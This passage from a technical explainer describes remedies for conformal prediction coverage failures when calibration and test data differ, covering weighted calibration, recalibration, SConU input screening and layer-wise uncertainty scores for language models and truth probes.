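One remedy, based on the weights in Barber and colleagues' bound, is to give less weight to calibration statements that are unlike the new one. Under the rule in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the threshold is the smallest score such that the calibration statements scoring at or below it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight, which includes a weight of 1 for the new statement.

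In the example with 100 unsuitable statements among 1,000, lowering their weight to 0.1 reduces the possible loss from 7.5 points to 0.8, but it also makes the effective calibration set smaller. At α = 0.1 the weights have to add up to at least 9, or every prediction set will contain every label.

This method assumes that the user knows in advance which calibration statements resemble the new ones. That is reasonable for data that drift over time, where recent examples can get more weight. Barber and colleagues used such weights on records of Australian electricity use and kept coverage near 90% during a period when the ordinary method's coverage fell far below that. But if the calibration statements are all about cities and the new statements are about drugs, all the calibration statements are roughly equally unsuitable. Lowering all their weights only makes the sets larger.

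Tibshirani and colleagues introduced another method in 2019, which weights each calibration example by how common its input is in the new data relative to the calibration data. Suppose statements about cities make up 80% of the calibration set and 20% of the new set, and statements about drugs make up the rest of each. Each city statement then gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each drug statement gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. The method assumes that the user knows these ratios or can estimate them well, and that a given activation is equally likely to belong to a true statement in both sets.

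Reweighting the calibration statements by a ratio cannot help when none of them cover the new statements' subject. Azizian and colleagues found that activations from different tasks form mostly separate clusters, so there may be no calibration statements with similar activations to weight more heavily.

The simplest solution is to label some new statements and recalibrate on those. A hundred are enough for coverage of 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points. This restores the guarantee but doesn't make the probe more accurate. For the harder subject in the first table, recalibration raises coverage from 61% to 90% and reduces the undecided share from 35% to 14%. However, the singleton error rises from 6.6% to 11.6%, because the old threshold left more of the doubtful statements undecided. A user who cares about the accuracy of definite answers should therefore choose α again after recalibrating.

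### Screening out unusual inputs

Another option is to refuse inputs that look unlike the calibration data. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that answer questions. It measures the model's uncertainty about each question by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. It then computes a conformal p-value for the new question, using this uncertainty in place of a nonconformity score, and gives no answer if the p-value is at or below a chosen level. This test doesn't require the correct answer to the new question.

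The test data were multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects, mostly with ten options. With Llama-3.1-8B calibrated on psychology questions and a target miss rate of 28%, the sets missed the correct answer for 83% of the maths questions. After screening, they missed it for 15% of the remaining maths questions.

This large improvement applies only to the questions that passed screening. Wang and colleagues set the screening level equal to the target miss rate, so the method can refuse up to 28% of questions even when nothing has changed. A stricter version, SConU-Pro, ignores calibration questions whose own prediction sets miss the correct answer. They argue that this version has the same limit on needless refusals, but that seems wrong, because leaving questions out of the count can only lower the p-value. SConU-Pro therefore refuses at least as many ordinary questions as SConU, and possibly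 many more.

Screening catches only the harmful changes that make the model measurably uncertain. A model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar subject, so a question can pass screening and still differ from the calibration questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single measure of uncertainty can't fully capture whether questions are exchangeable, and suggest testing several measures at once. The swap in the first table would be the worst case for a truth probe, because every score looks ordinary.

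### Better internal scores

The last remedy keeps the conformal step unchanged but uses a score meant to change less between subjects. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) built such a score from all of a model's layers. At each layer, they convert the activations into next-word probabilities and measure how surprising a sampled answer is, first without the question and then with it. The layer contributes the drop in average surprise per token, so a fall from 3.0 to 1.2 contributes 1.8, and a rise makes the contribution negative. Half of the final score is the sum over layers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 among the sampled answers, and the other half is how often the model gave that answer.

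They tested this score on the same exam questions, again calibrating on one subject and testing on another, and compared it with SConU-Pro. Averaged over five models, the miss rate fell from 0.144 to 0.119 and the set size from 2.17 to 1.80. Both fell for every model, so larger sets don't explain the lower miss rate, and the new score probably ranks the answers better. The gains were smaller when calibration and test questions came from the same medical exam. With one Qwen model, the miss rate fell from 0.232 to 0.226 and the set size from 1.70 to 1.63.

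Wang, Kuang and colleagues say that the method does not restore the guarantee. It assumes that the new score ranks right answers above wrong ones more consistently across subjects, which should be tested for each new use. A truth probe that combined several layers might benefit similarly. But the layer-wise score has no trained direction, so its results don't show whether a direction learned on one task would work any better on another.
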